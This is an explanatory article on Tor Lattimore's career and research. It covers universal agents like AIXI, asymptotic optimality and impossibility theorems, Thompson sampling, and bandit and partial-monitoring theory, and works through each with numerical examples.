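# Tor Lattimore: Career, Research and Views on General Intelligence

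## Who is Tor Lattimore, and what problems has he worked on?

Tor Lattimore is a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, in London. He works on the mathematics of learning by trial and error. He studies how a learner should choose among actions when it does not yet know their consequences, and how much reward it must lose while it learns them. His doctoral thesis studied this problem in nearly its most general form, where an agent could face almost any environment a computer can simulate. Most of his later papers, and both of his books, concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options. In 2026 he moved to DeepMind's provenance team, which works on SynthID, a system for marking AI-generated content.

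### Career

Lattimore writes in a biographical note, *Tor Lattimore*, that he did his doctorate at the Australian National University in Canberra under Marcus Hutter, then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Alberta and an assistant professorship at Indiana University Bloomington before joining DeepMind. Most of the dates come from the addresses on his papers. He was in Canberra by July 2011, the date on Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), a paper that much of his early work builds on. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) date his thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, to 2013 in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*.

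That 2016 paper lists Lattimore's address as Alberta. He worked there with Csaba Szepesvári, a professor of computing science who, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Tor Lattimore*, supervised him. *The End of Optimism?* (October 2016), which he wrote with Szepesvári, lists him at Indiana, and *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a 2017 conference paper by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, lists him at DeepMind. The addresses don't show when each job began, so these dates are approximate, but his stay at Indiana seems to have been short.

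Both of his mentors joined DeepMind. Szepesvári writes in *Csaba Szepesvári* that he began leading its Foundations team in 2017, on partial leave from Alberta. Hutter moved to DeepMind in London in 2019.

ML Anthology's *Lattimore, Tor*, an index of 72 of his publications from 2011 to 2025, shows his turn from general agents to bandits. Hutter co-authored all seven papers from 2011 to 2013. Lattimore's first papers with Szepesvári appeared in 2014, on dividing resources among tasks and on how long to wait for something that may never come. From then on, most of his papers are about bandits, though he returned to Hutter's problems in 2016 and 2017, and the three researchers' careers continued to overlap. Some of his later work is closer to applications, such as ordering search results, searching through trees of possible moves, and choosing which letters to test in a device that lets people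 spell using brain signals.

On his website, Lattimore sums up the years before 2026 as "working on bandits and related topics". In his news entry for 2026, he reports that his notes on bandit convex optimisation, which he had put online by January 2024, became his second book, and that he joined the provenance team.

### Acting in an unknown environment

Hutter's students worked on reinforcement learning, which means learning to act well from rewards. An agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward (here a number between 0 and 1), and this repeats forever. The history is the record of everything so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history, and an environment is a rule that assigns the next observation and reward to each history and action. In the 2011 paper the environments are deterministic, so the same history and action always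 bring the same result. Environments in the 2016 paper can involve chance.

Neither paper assumes that the environment ever returns to an earlier state, which is what "general" refers to in general reinforcement learning. Most theory in the field concerns Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and it commonly assumes that the learner visits every state repeatedly. Leike and colleagues note that only the simplest applications satisfy these conditions. For example, a person who sells a house or crashes a car can't go back and try the same situation again.

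Since the loop never ends, total reward can be infinite, and then it no longer separates a good policy from a mediocre one. The usual remedy is discounting. Each time step $k$ gets a weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights must add up to a finite number. The value of a policy from step $t$ onward, in a deterministic environment, is

$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k, \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k ,$$

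where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the weight that remains, keeps the value between 0 and 1 however late it is. With chance in the environment, the expected value takes the place of the sum.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent looks. It is the number of steps that account for nearly all the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$, with $\gamma=0.9$, the next 22 rewards account for just over 90 per cent of the remaining weight at any step. If instead $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the remaining weight at step $t$ is $1/t$, and the agent must count $9t$ rewards to reach 90 per cent of it, which means 90 rewards at step 10 and 9,000 at step 1,000. This agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. Lattimore and Hutter wanted to allow for that, partly because people also tend to grow less short-sighted with age, and partly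 because which of their theorems hold turned out to depend on the horizon. In both examples the weights are attached to fixed time steps, so the relative importance of two future rewards does not change as they get closer, and the agent has no reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed.

If the agent knew its environment, it could find the best policy by computation alone, though the amount required might be infeasible. When it does not know, it has to balance exploring, which means trying actions to learn what they do, against exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence. *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, illustrates this with a machine that has two levers. Someone has pulled each lever five times, and ten pulls remain. The left lever paid $10 twice and the right one paid $10 once, for averages of $4 and $2 per pull. Five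 pulls are very little evidence, so the right lever may only have been unlucky, but testing it further leaves fewer pulls for the lever that looks better.

### AIXI and Hutter's programme

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in general, including when it faces this conflict. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe it as a Bayesian agent with a universal class of hypotheses and a "Solomonoff prior". The hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. The prior favours simplicity by giving each environment a starting weight that roughly halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. After each step, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights. A deterministic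 environment that predicts one observation wrongly drops to zero permanently. To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible sequence of future actions and outcomes, averages the discounted rewards over the remaining environments by weight, and takes the first action of the best policy. No computer can carry this out, because the weights depend on what arbitrary programs eventually output, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

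Hutter's research group was built around an agent nobody can run. In *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he calls the approach "top-down", which means first defining the ideal, then asking what a feasible system could keep of it. His course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the field's aim as building general-purpose superintelligence rather than software for particular problems. Lattimore describes the same ambition in his thesis abstract, where he says a universal agent could play chess, make money in finance, do the washing up and "write beautiful poetry (if rewarding)". He treats efficient use of data and efficient use of computation as separate difficulties. He set computation aside to ask how fast any agent could learn, however much computing power it had, and how large a class of environments still permits learning at all.

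Lattimore and Hutter chose the class of computable environments because it includes the real world if a computer could in principle simulate the physical universe, perhaps with access to random noise. They acknowledge that the universe being computable in this sense is a philosophical assumption that nobody can prove.

In 2010 Laurent Orseau, later a co-author of Lattimore's, proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI, averaged over time, would come to do as well as the best policy in every computable environment. The conjecture was natural because an agent that plans with probabilities also considers what it would learn from each action, and so should explore exactly as much as is worthwhile. A simple example shows how an agent can fail to explore at all. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while an untried one leads permanently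 either to a reward of 1 at every step or to a reward of 0. If the agent gives the good outcome a weight of 10 per cent, it values the untried action at 0.1 per step and declines it. It then sees nothing that would change that weight, so it keeps declining for ever, even if the untried action would have led to the reward of 1.

The agent behaves sensibly given its beliefs, but those beliefs come from its prior, and it never has the experiences that would correct them. Leike and colleagues report a more drastic version of this problem, which Leike and Hutter had published in 2015: a sufficiently bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent following almost any policy, however poor, as long as the policy earns some reward. As a student, Lattimore studied whether another kind of agent could do better.

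### Bandits and regret

A bandit problem keeps the conflict between exploring and exploiting and removes nearly everything else. William R. Thompson introduced such problems in 1933 out of concern that it was cruel for medical trials to keep assigning treatments blindly as evidence built up that one of them was worse. The name dates from the 1950s. Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush had been running mice through a T-shaped maze, and they had a two-lever machine built to study the same choice in people. Slot machines were known as "one-armed bandits", so the new machine was called a "two-armed bandit". Technology companies now use bandit algorithms to choose news items, prices and advertisements.

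In the basic version there are $k$ actions, and action $a$ pays a random reward with a fixed average $\mu_a$ that the learner does not know. Over $n$ rounds the learner picks an action $A_t$ on the basis of past choices and rewards, and receives a reward $X_t$. Total reward is a poor score by itself, since it depends on how generous the levers happen to be. Regret compares the learner with someone who knew the best lever from the start:

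$$R_n = n\max_a \mu_a - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t\right].$$

Suppose two levers give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Over a hundred pulls, the expected total is 60 for the better lever and 50 for the worse one, so a learner that only pulls the worse lever has a regret of 10. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.1 to the regret, so a learner that alternates between the two has a regret of 5.

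A smarter strategy is to try each lever ten times and then stay with whichever paid more. If each pull pays either 0 or 1, and a coin toss settles ties, the learner ends up on the wrong lever about one time in three. The trial adds 1 to the regret and the risk of choosing wrongly adds about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3.6. Testing each lever thirty times cuts the chance of error to about one in five, but the regret rises slightly, to about 3.9, because the testing alone now adds 3. The right amount of testing depends on the gap between the levers, which the learner does not know. Much of bandit theory studies rules that adjust to the gap as evidence comes in. At a minimum, regret should grow more slowly than $n$, so that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

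Lattimore and Szepesvári state this model's limits in their textbook. The model assumes that the learner sees its reward in every round, an assumption dropped in partial monitoring, a generalisation Lattimore also worked on. The learner also never has to plan, because its choice in one round doesn't affect the options or rewards in later rounds. In the example, a wrong pull loses 0.1 in reward, and the same levers remain available afterwards.

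General environments lack this protection. An agent might have to choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, with no way back. If it takes the left door with probability $q$, its expected regret over $n$ steps is $(1-q)n$ when the left door is the good one and $qn$ when it is the bad one. At least one of these is $n/2$ or more, so no learner can have regret that grows more slowly than $n$ in both cases. If the doors were levers with the same rewards, the agent could pull one once and learn which was better, with regret of at most 1. This is why Leike and colleagues could bound regret in general environments only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, an assumption they call unavoidable.

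Judging an agent by its performance in the distant future avoids the impossibility, but Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" then counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from inside it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a later paper on a software demonstration of these agents, adds that where traps exist and the agent is uncertain about them, it can meet this standard only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into one.

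## What did he prove about universal agents?

Lattimore's early theorems are about how much an agent must explore to do well in every computable environment. They build on the discovery that AIXI explores too little. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and that the same is true for any fixed prior, so choosing a better prior does not solve the problem.

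An agent of this kind can explore at first and then stop. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a case with two actions. The first always pays 1/2. The second either never pays, or pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives "never" a probability of one half and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with a quarter on the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once immediately is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. "Never" now has a probability of 102/103 and another trial is worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts paying at step 200, the agent forgoes half a unit of reward per step from then on.

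After Orseau's result, Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could match the best policy on average over time.

### Two standards

Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best value available in environment $\mu$ after history $h_t$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the value of the agent's own policy from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment in the class,

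$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right]=0 .$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap vanishes only on average:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right]=0 .$$

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them shrinks toward zero. Both weak and strong optimality compare the agent's expected future reward with the best achievable from its current situation, so an agent trapped in an inescapable "hell" satisfies both. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was unavoidable for any learner in a world where mistakes may be irreversible.

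### Three impossibility results

The first result is that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, whatever computable discount function the agent uses. The proof needs only two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which always gives 0. At a discount of 0.9, three "downs" followed by "up" forever has a value of $0.9^3\times 0.5$, or about 0.36, while staying with "up" has a value of 0.5. An agent that kept making runs of three "downs" would fall about 0.14 short of the optimal value each time it started one, so a strongly optimal agent must make no such runs after some step $T$.

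A second environment differs from the original only from step $T$ onward. "Up" still gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" still gives 0 at first, but the third "down" in a row gives 1, and so does every "down" after it. An unbroken run of "down" therefore earns 0, 0 and then 1 forever, which is worth $0.9^2=0.81$. The agent never discovers this because it sees the same rewards as in the original environment and so takes the same actions, which never include three "down"s in a row after step $T$. Its value stays at 0.5 or below, so the gap never closes.

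The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. Given the agent's program, one can write an environment that runs the same program to predict the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent never receives any reward, although it could have received 1 at every step.

The third concerns far-sighted agents. Under the discount $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and no weakly optimal policy exists, computable or not. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4, and a reward of 1 unlocks only after a run of "downs" from some step $t$ to step $2t$. Half the remaining discount weight falls on the run and half on what follows, so the run is worth making: its value is at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times 1=\tfrac58$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for always choosing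 "up". But each run takes up half of the agent's life so far, and if nothing unlocks, it pulls the lifetime average of the agent's value at least 1/64 below the optimum. An agent that makes these runs infinitely often is therefore not weakly optimal in the environment with no hidden reward, and one that eventually stops is not weakly optimal in an environment where the reward becomes available afterwards.

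### An agent that succeeds

Geometric discounting keeps the horizon fixed, and for this case Lattimore and Hutter built a weakly optimal agent. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments. When it isn't exploring, it finds the first environment on the list that is consistent with its whole history and takes the action that would be best there. At step $k$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/k$, and for the next $\log k$ steps it picks its actions by coin toss.

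The argument that this works has three parts. First, the agent eventually stops changing models. It moves down the list only when an observation refutes its current model, and it can't move past the true environment because no observation refutes that one.

Second, the model it settles on must be good enough. Suppose that acting on it lost a noticeable amount of value over a lasting fraction of steps. The probabilities $1/k$ at those steps would add up to infinity, so infinitely many bursts would begin there. The bursts keep lengthening, so all but the early ones outlast the effective horizon $h$. In each of these longer bursts, the coin tosses have a chance of at least $2^{-(h+1)}$ of reproducing the truly best actions, so over infinitely many bursts they eventually would. The observations that followed would contradict the model, and the agent would have dropped it.

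Third, the agent spends almost none of its time exploring. With natural logarithms, it begins about 14 bursts of exploration in its first million steps and spends roughly 95 steps on them in total.

So little exploration also makes the agent extremely slow. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the reward of 1 unlocks after twenty "downs", which makes the run worth 0.82. The theorem guarantees only that the agent will discover this run eventually. If it can do so only through the coin tosses, it needs about two million of them on average, and it will not have made that many until roughly step $10^{890}$.

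This agent is not computable either, because no algorithm can in general find the first consistent environment on the list. Lattimore and Hutter gave four replies to the worry that their theorems doom artificial general intelligence. A computable agent with access to true random noise might still succeed, though elsewhere in the paper they call this unlikely. The environment that defeats a computable agent is about as complex as the agent and seems to have to be adversarial, which the world in general does not appear to be. In practice, people care about an agent's behaviour within a finite time. Finally, one can look for a weaker but still useful standard.

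The reply about adversaries answers the second theorem well, with one exception that they point out themselves. If the environment contains another learning agent, the two could enter an endless arms race of complexity. The reply answers the first theorem less well, since a world can change without anyone intending it after an agent has stopped checking. They also showed that, given random noise, their construction becomes computable for smaller classes of environments that a program can list, such as the class of deterministic decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards.

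### The thesis and the cost of learning

In his thesis, Lattimore studied the speed and scope of learning, how to measure intelligence, and what an agent's loss function should be. He considered prediction, where the learner's guesses don't change the world, as well as action. He calls some of the results "quite negative", especially for action, but shows that some form of learning is usually possible if the class is not too large.

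One chapter repairs AIXI by adding exploration, as he and Hutter had proposed in 2011. The resulting agent, BayesExp, normally plans as AIXI does. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it switches for a while to the policy it expects to change its beliefs most. According to Leike and colleagues, BayesExp is also weakly optimal in environments that involve chance, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

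*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) bounds the number of mistakes an agent makes while learning, which the results above do not. It covers the case where the agent knows that the true environment is one of $N$ candidates, which can be of any kind. Sample-complexity here counts these mistakes, which are the steps at which the agent's policy falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best value. The bound must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ whichever candidate is true.

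Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), searches at each decision for the two remaining candidates and the policy for which the predicted rewards differ most over the effective horizon. If the difference is at most $\epsilon/4$, all the remaining candidates predict similar rewards for every policy the algorithm considers, so it can safely follow the best policy for any one candidate. If the difference is larger, MERL spends a full horizon following the policy that produced the difference and compares the reward it collects with the two predictions, at least one of which must be wrong by more than $\epsilon/8$. A single trial proves little when rewards are random, so MERL adds up each candidate's errors and discards a candidate once its total is too large to be explained by chance.

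The usual algorithms instead estimate how often each state leads to each other state. That is impossible here, because a full history never occurs twice. The agent can still compare its rewards over a stretch of time with predictions.

Write $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, which sets the scale of the effective horizon. Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the number of steps at which MERL is not near-optimal is at most of order

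$$\frac{N H^3}{\epsilon^2}\,\log^2\frac{N H}{\delta\epsilon} ,$$

which grows with $N$ as $N\log^2 N$. Lattimore and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $\frac{N H^3}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$, using environments that amount to a bandit problem with $N$ actions. In each environment a different action is slightly better than the rest, and no learner can find it without testing them all. In general, then, the dependence on $N$ can improve only by logarithmic factors.

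The guarantee is far from practical. For ten candidates, with $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the paper's formula allows several quadrillion bad steps. Computing the policies can also take time exponential in the horizon. The bound is loose when the candidates share structure. For decision processes with finitely many states, it grows exponentially with the number of states, while the bounds for specialised algorithms grow at most quadratically. Those algorithms do better because what they learn about one state rules out many candidates at once.

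The result extends to some infinite classes. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. If finitely many balls of radius $\epsilon$ cover the class, MERL can test balls instead of single environments, and the number of balls replaces $N$ in the bound. The class of all computable environments is too large for this, and no agent has a finite bound for it.

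They also noticed that their criterion can favour the wrong behaviour. In some artificial classes, an agent minimises its number of suboptimal steps by jumping straight into a trap that gives almost no reward for ever, since no later action is then a mistake. They consider this a flaw in the criterion, because jumping into such a trap is bad "by any realistic measure".

### Thompson sampling

In 2016 Lattimore returned to the problem with Leike, Orseau and Hutter. Their agent keeps AIXI's probabilities over environments, but it draws one environment at random according to those current probabilities, acts as if it were the true one for a full effective horizon, and then draws again. AIXI averages over its hypotheses, so an unlikely but attractive one may never affect what it does. With the new agent's method, called Thompson sampling, a hypothesis with a probability of 10 per cent determines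 the agent's actions in about one draw out of ten.

The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and testing the policy that is best there. When the agent draws a false environment in which another policy would do better, it tries that policy, and the false environment then loses its probability. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in a countable class, including environments that involve chance.

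They called this asymptotic optimality in mean, and it holds for any discount function, even the far-sighted one for which weak optimality is impossible. The two standards treat rare, long mistakes differently. Suppose an agent decides at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on whether to explore until the next decision, and explores with probability $1/j$ at the $j$-th decision. It will explore infinitely often, and each exploration will take up half of its steps so far, so its average over time drops again each time. But the probability that it is exploring at a given step tends to zero, and so does its expected loss.

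The agent is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which testing for a hidden reward takes two steps. After the first step, the best action in the true environment is to turn back, but the agent is committed to the environment it drew and continues. At a discount of 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. Thompson sampling can also explore too much. Suppose there are 101 levers, where the first gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown lever gives 1 and the others give 0. Over 100 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever has a regret of 1, while Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one.

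Regret is a stricter test than asymptotic optimality, which only concerns how well an agent eventually acts from wherever it ends up. Regret also counts early losses, including those from traps. To bound it, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. Compare an agent that has always followed the best policy with one that follows the worst policy until step $t$ and then switches to the best. In a recoverable environment, the difference in their expected value from step $t$ onward shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Given this and a well-behaved discount function, regret grows more slowly than time, so the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy for the environment.

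The strength of the assumption depends on the discount. If an agent always looks the same distance ahead, recovery has to become ever faster as the agent ages, which excludes even many simple worlds where it can always recover. A slowly growing horizon makes the assumption less restrictive. Lattimore's thesis gives the example of the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, for which 90 per cent of the remaining weight falls within about 51 steps at step 100 and about 466 steps at step 10,000. The agent has more and more time to recover, but its horizon is a shrinking fraction of its age.

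### Strong optimality, and its price

Leike and colleagues left open whether an agent that randomises could be strongly optimal. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that such an agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, as long as its horizon stays bounded. Geometric discounting satisfies that condition.

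This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, which treats a policy as a fixed rule giving one definite action for each history. Every run of "downs" by such a policy opens a full-sized gap in value. If its loss is to tend to zero, there must be a last run, and the environment can change after it without the agent finding out. A randomising agent can make runs ever less likely without ruling them out. If it plays "down" at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, deciding afresh each time, its expected loss tends to zero. But the chance of three "downs" in a row is about $1/t$, and these chances add up to infinity, so the agent makes the run infinitely often. There is therefore no step $T$ after which a change is sure to go undiscovered. The agent must decide afresh at each step because committing to finish the run would cause the same repeated drops in value as Thompson sampling.

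A fixed schedule does not work in every environment. If something is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, this agent will explore at only finitely many of those steps. The 2019 agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), explores according to what it expects to learn. It considers "expeditions" of every length, and the more it expects an expedition to change its beliefs, the more likely it is to take the next step of that expedition. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. As it does, Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps. Inq is still an ideal because its prior depends on the length of each environment's shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general.

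The same three researchers then asked what happens to such an agent in a dangerous world. Leike, Lattimore and their co-authors had given an informal answer in 2017, writing that, in general, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved a precise version. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any event either happens to a strongly optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer destroy itself, which they call "incapacitated".

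The proof uses the same kind of hidden reward as the 2011 theorem. Suppose an agent tries some plan only finitely often, even though it keeps getting the chance. In some computable environment that fits everything it has seen, one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment has to allow for this one, so it must try every plan infinitely often, including plans that might kill it. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than one in 20,000. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. For Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the conclusion holds even without the assumption about near-maximal reward.

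Orseau discovered that AIXI can stop exploring. It may do so because it calculates that the risk is not worth taking, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable. But stopping is reasonable only if the agent's prior is, because an agent that stops exploring early also keeps its early errors.

They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, but Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

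## Why did he turn to bandits, and what did he find?

Lattimore has explained in print why bandits are worth studying, but apparently not why he took them up himself. In the abstract of his 2021 lecture *Stochastic bandits*, he describes a bandit problem as reinforcement learning without the controlled state, which means the learner's actions do not change the situation it faces next. Many of the principles carry over to reinforcement learning, and the simplification "permits a more complete understanding and practical algorithms".

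Lattimore and Szepesvári also write in their textbook that a rich enough class of environments can model almost anything, but "with too much generality it becomes impossible to say much". They like the subject's links to other branches of mathematics ("What fun!") and its applications. But they admit that, although clinical trials have motivated the research for 80 years, they know of none that has used a bandit algorithm.

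He doesn't explain his change of subject in the book's preface or on his website, so what follows is inference. The remark about generality fits his experience. By 2013 he had proved several theorems about what universal agents can't do, and his lower bound on how hard learning is came from what was essentially a bandit problem. A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that he went to Alberta to work with Szepesvári, who was already studying bandits.

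Lattimore moved to bandits over about a year. Of the four papers that ML Anthology lists for 2014, one is with Hutter, on adding exploration to Bayesian agents, and the other three are about bandits or closely related problems. Both papers from 2015 are about bandits. His work with Hutter overlapped with his bandit research until 2017, and after that Hutter appears on the list only once, as a co-author of a 2021 paper on a kind of neural network. Lattimore seems to have thought he had left reinforcement learning, since in March 2020 he wrote that he had "finally returned to RL" for a project with Szepesvári and another colleague.

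### Where optimism fails

In 2016 the standard algorithms for linear bandits all used either optimism or Thompson sampling. An optimistic learner works out the highest average reward that its data leave plausible for each lever, and pulls the lever with the highest figure. If a lever has paid $\hat\mu$ on average over $T$ pulls, and the noise has variance 1, the figure is roughly

$$\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\log n}{T}} .$$

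The learner loses nothing by pulling a lever that is as good as hoped, and if the lever is worse, further pulls lower the learner's estimate of it. When the levers are unrelated, no strategy does better in the long run. A lever whose average reward is $\Delta$ below that of the best one adds about $(2/\Delta)\log n$ to the regret, which matches a lower bound that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985.

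In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári showed that optimism can do badly once one action carries information about another. In a linear bandit each action is a list of numbers, and so is the unknown parameter $\theta$. The average reward is what you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Their example needs only three actions. With convenient numbers, it looks like this:

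| Action | Average reward if $\theta=(1,s)$ | True reward, with $s=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B = (0, 1) | $s$ | 0 |
| C = (0.99, 0.02) | $0.99+0.02s$ | 0.99 |

The learner pulls A most of the time, so it soon estimates the first entry of $\theta$ accurately. But pulling A gives it no information about $s$, and C is better than A if $s$ is above 0.5. The learner therefore has to establish that $s$ is below 0.5, and it needs to be more certain of this when $n$ is larger, because it would repeat a mistake for longer.

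B measures $s$ directly, so about $8\log n$ pulls are enough. Each pull adds 1 to the regret, for a total of $8\log n$. C depends on $s$ only through the factor 0.02, so using C alone would take about $20{,}000\log n$ pulls. Each of these adds 0.01, for a total of $200\log n$. Learning $s$ from C therefore incurs 25 times as much regret as learning it from B, even though B looks like a terrible action.

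An optimistic learner never makes this comparison. It pulls B only while $s$ might be above 1, which would make B the best action, and about $2\log n$ pulls rule that out. It then drops B without having ruled out values of $s$ between 0.5 and 1, so it has to get the remaining information from C. That takes about $15{,}000\log n$ more pulls and brings the total regret to roughly $152\log n$. Over a million rounds, this is about 2,100, compared with 110 for the best strategy. As C gets closer to A, the long-run ratio between the two regrets grows without limit.

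Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because once B is very unlikely to be the best action, the learner almost never draws a hypothesis under which it would pull B. This is consistent with his theorem from the same year that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments, because asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on what an agent loses while it learns.

The result matters less in practice than the title suggests. Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that both methods are close to optimal when judged by the worst possible $\theta$. They also call their own strategy "extraordinarily naive", although it reaches the optimal rate. It pulls a few basic actions about $\sqrt{\log n}$ times each, uses the results to calculate how often to pull each action, and follows that plan unless its estimates drift. In the example, with a million rounds, it would start by pulling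 A and B four times each. Its estimates would then typically be off by about 0.5, while the difference between A and C is only 0.01. The theorem describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without bound, and it may take a very large number of rounds to get close to that limit.

The example has nevertheless become a standard test. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) presents it as the classic case against optimism, and reports new algorithms that do much better on it than the usual optimistic and Thompson sampling methods. One of them performs about as well as information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's regret against the information the learner expects to gain from it. Lattimore had also worked on that method, and co-wrote a 2021 paper on an asymptotically optimal version.

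### Learning without seeing the loss

In the linear example, the optimistic learner observed its reward in every round. Partial monitoring drops this assumption, and optimism can then fail completely. The learner starts with a table of the loss and feedback for every action under every outcome, but during play it observes only the feedback. An adversary chooses the outcomes, so the setting requires no assumption about how they are generated. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action for the whole sequence.

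Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) use a spam filter as an example in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*. For each email, the filter can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, but the filter receives no feedback on which it was. "Don't know" incurs a fixed loss $c$ and reveals whether the email was spam.

How fast regret must grow depends on $c$. Suppose a fraction $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the emails are spam, where $\delta$ is small. The filter needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ revealed emails to detect this. If $c=\tfrac12$, each revealed email adds $\delta$ to the regret, for a total of about $1/\delta$. If the filter instead guesses without revealing enough emails to tell, and guesses wrongly, its regret is about $\delta n$. The worst case is when these two amounts are equal, which happens at $\delta$ of about $1/\sqrt n$ and gives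 regret of order $\sqrt n$.

Now let $c=0.6$. Each revealed email adds at least 0.1 to the regret, however small $\delta$ is, so finding out which answer is better adds regret on the order of $1/\delta^2$. This equals $\delta n$ when $\delta$ is about $n^{-1/3}$, and the total regret is then of order $n^{2/3}$. An optimistic filter would do much worse, because "don't know" can never be the best answer when $c=0.6$, so the filter would never choose it and never learn anything.

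Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | In the spam filter | Growth of regret | Size for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | $c=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | $0<c\le\tfrac12$ | $\sqrt n$ | 1,000 |
| Hard | $c>\tfrac12$ | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | no "don't know" option | $n$ | 1,000,000 |

(The sizes leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

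The general rule follows the same logic. Each action has a region of outcome mixes where it is best, and two actions are neighbours if their regions share a border. A game is easy if the learner can compare any two neighbours using only actions that are also best on that border, because such actions add almost no loss when the choice is close. It is hard if comparing some neighbours requires an action with a higher loss there, and hopeless if no combination of actions can compare them. In a game with no neighbours, one action is always best.

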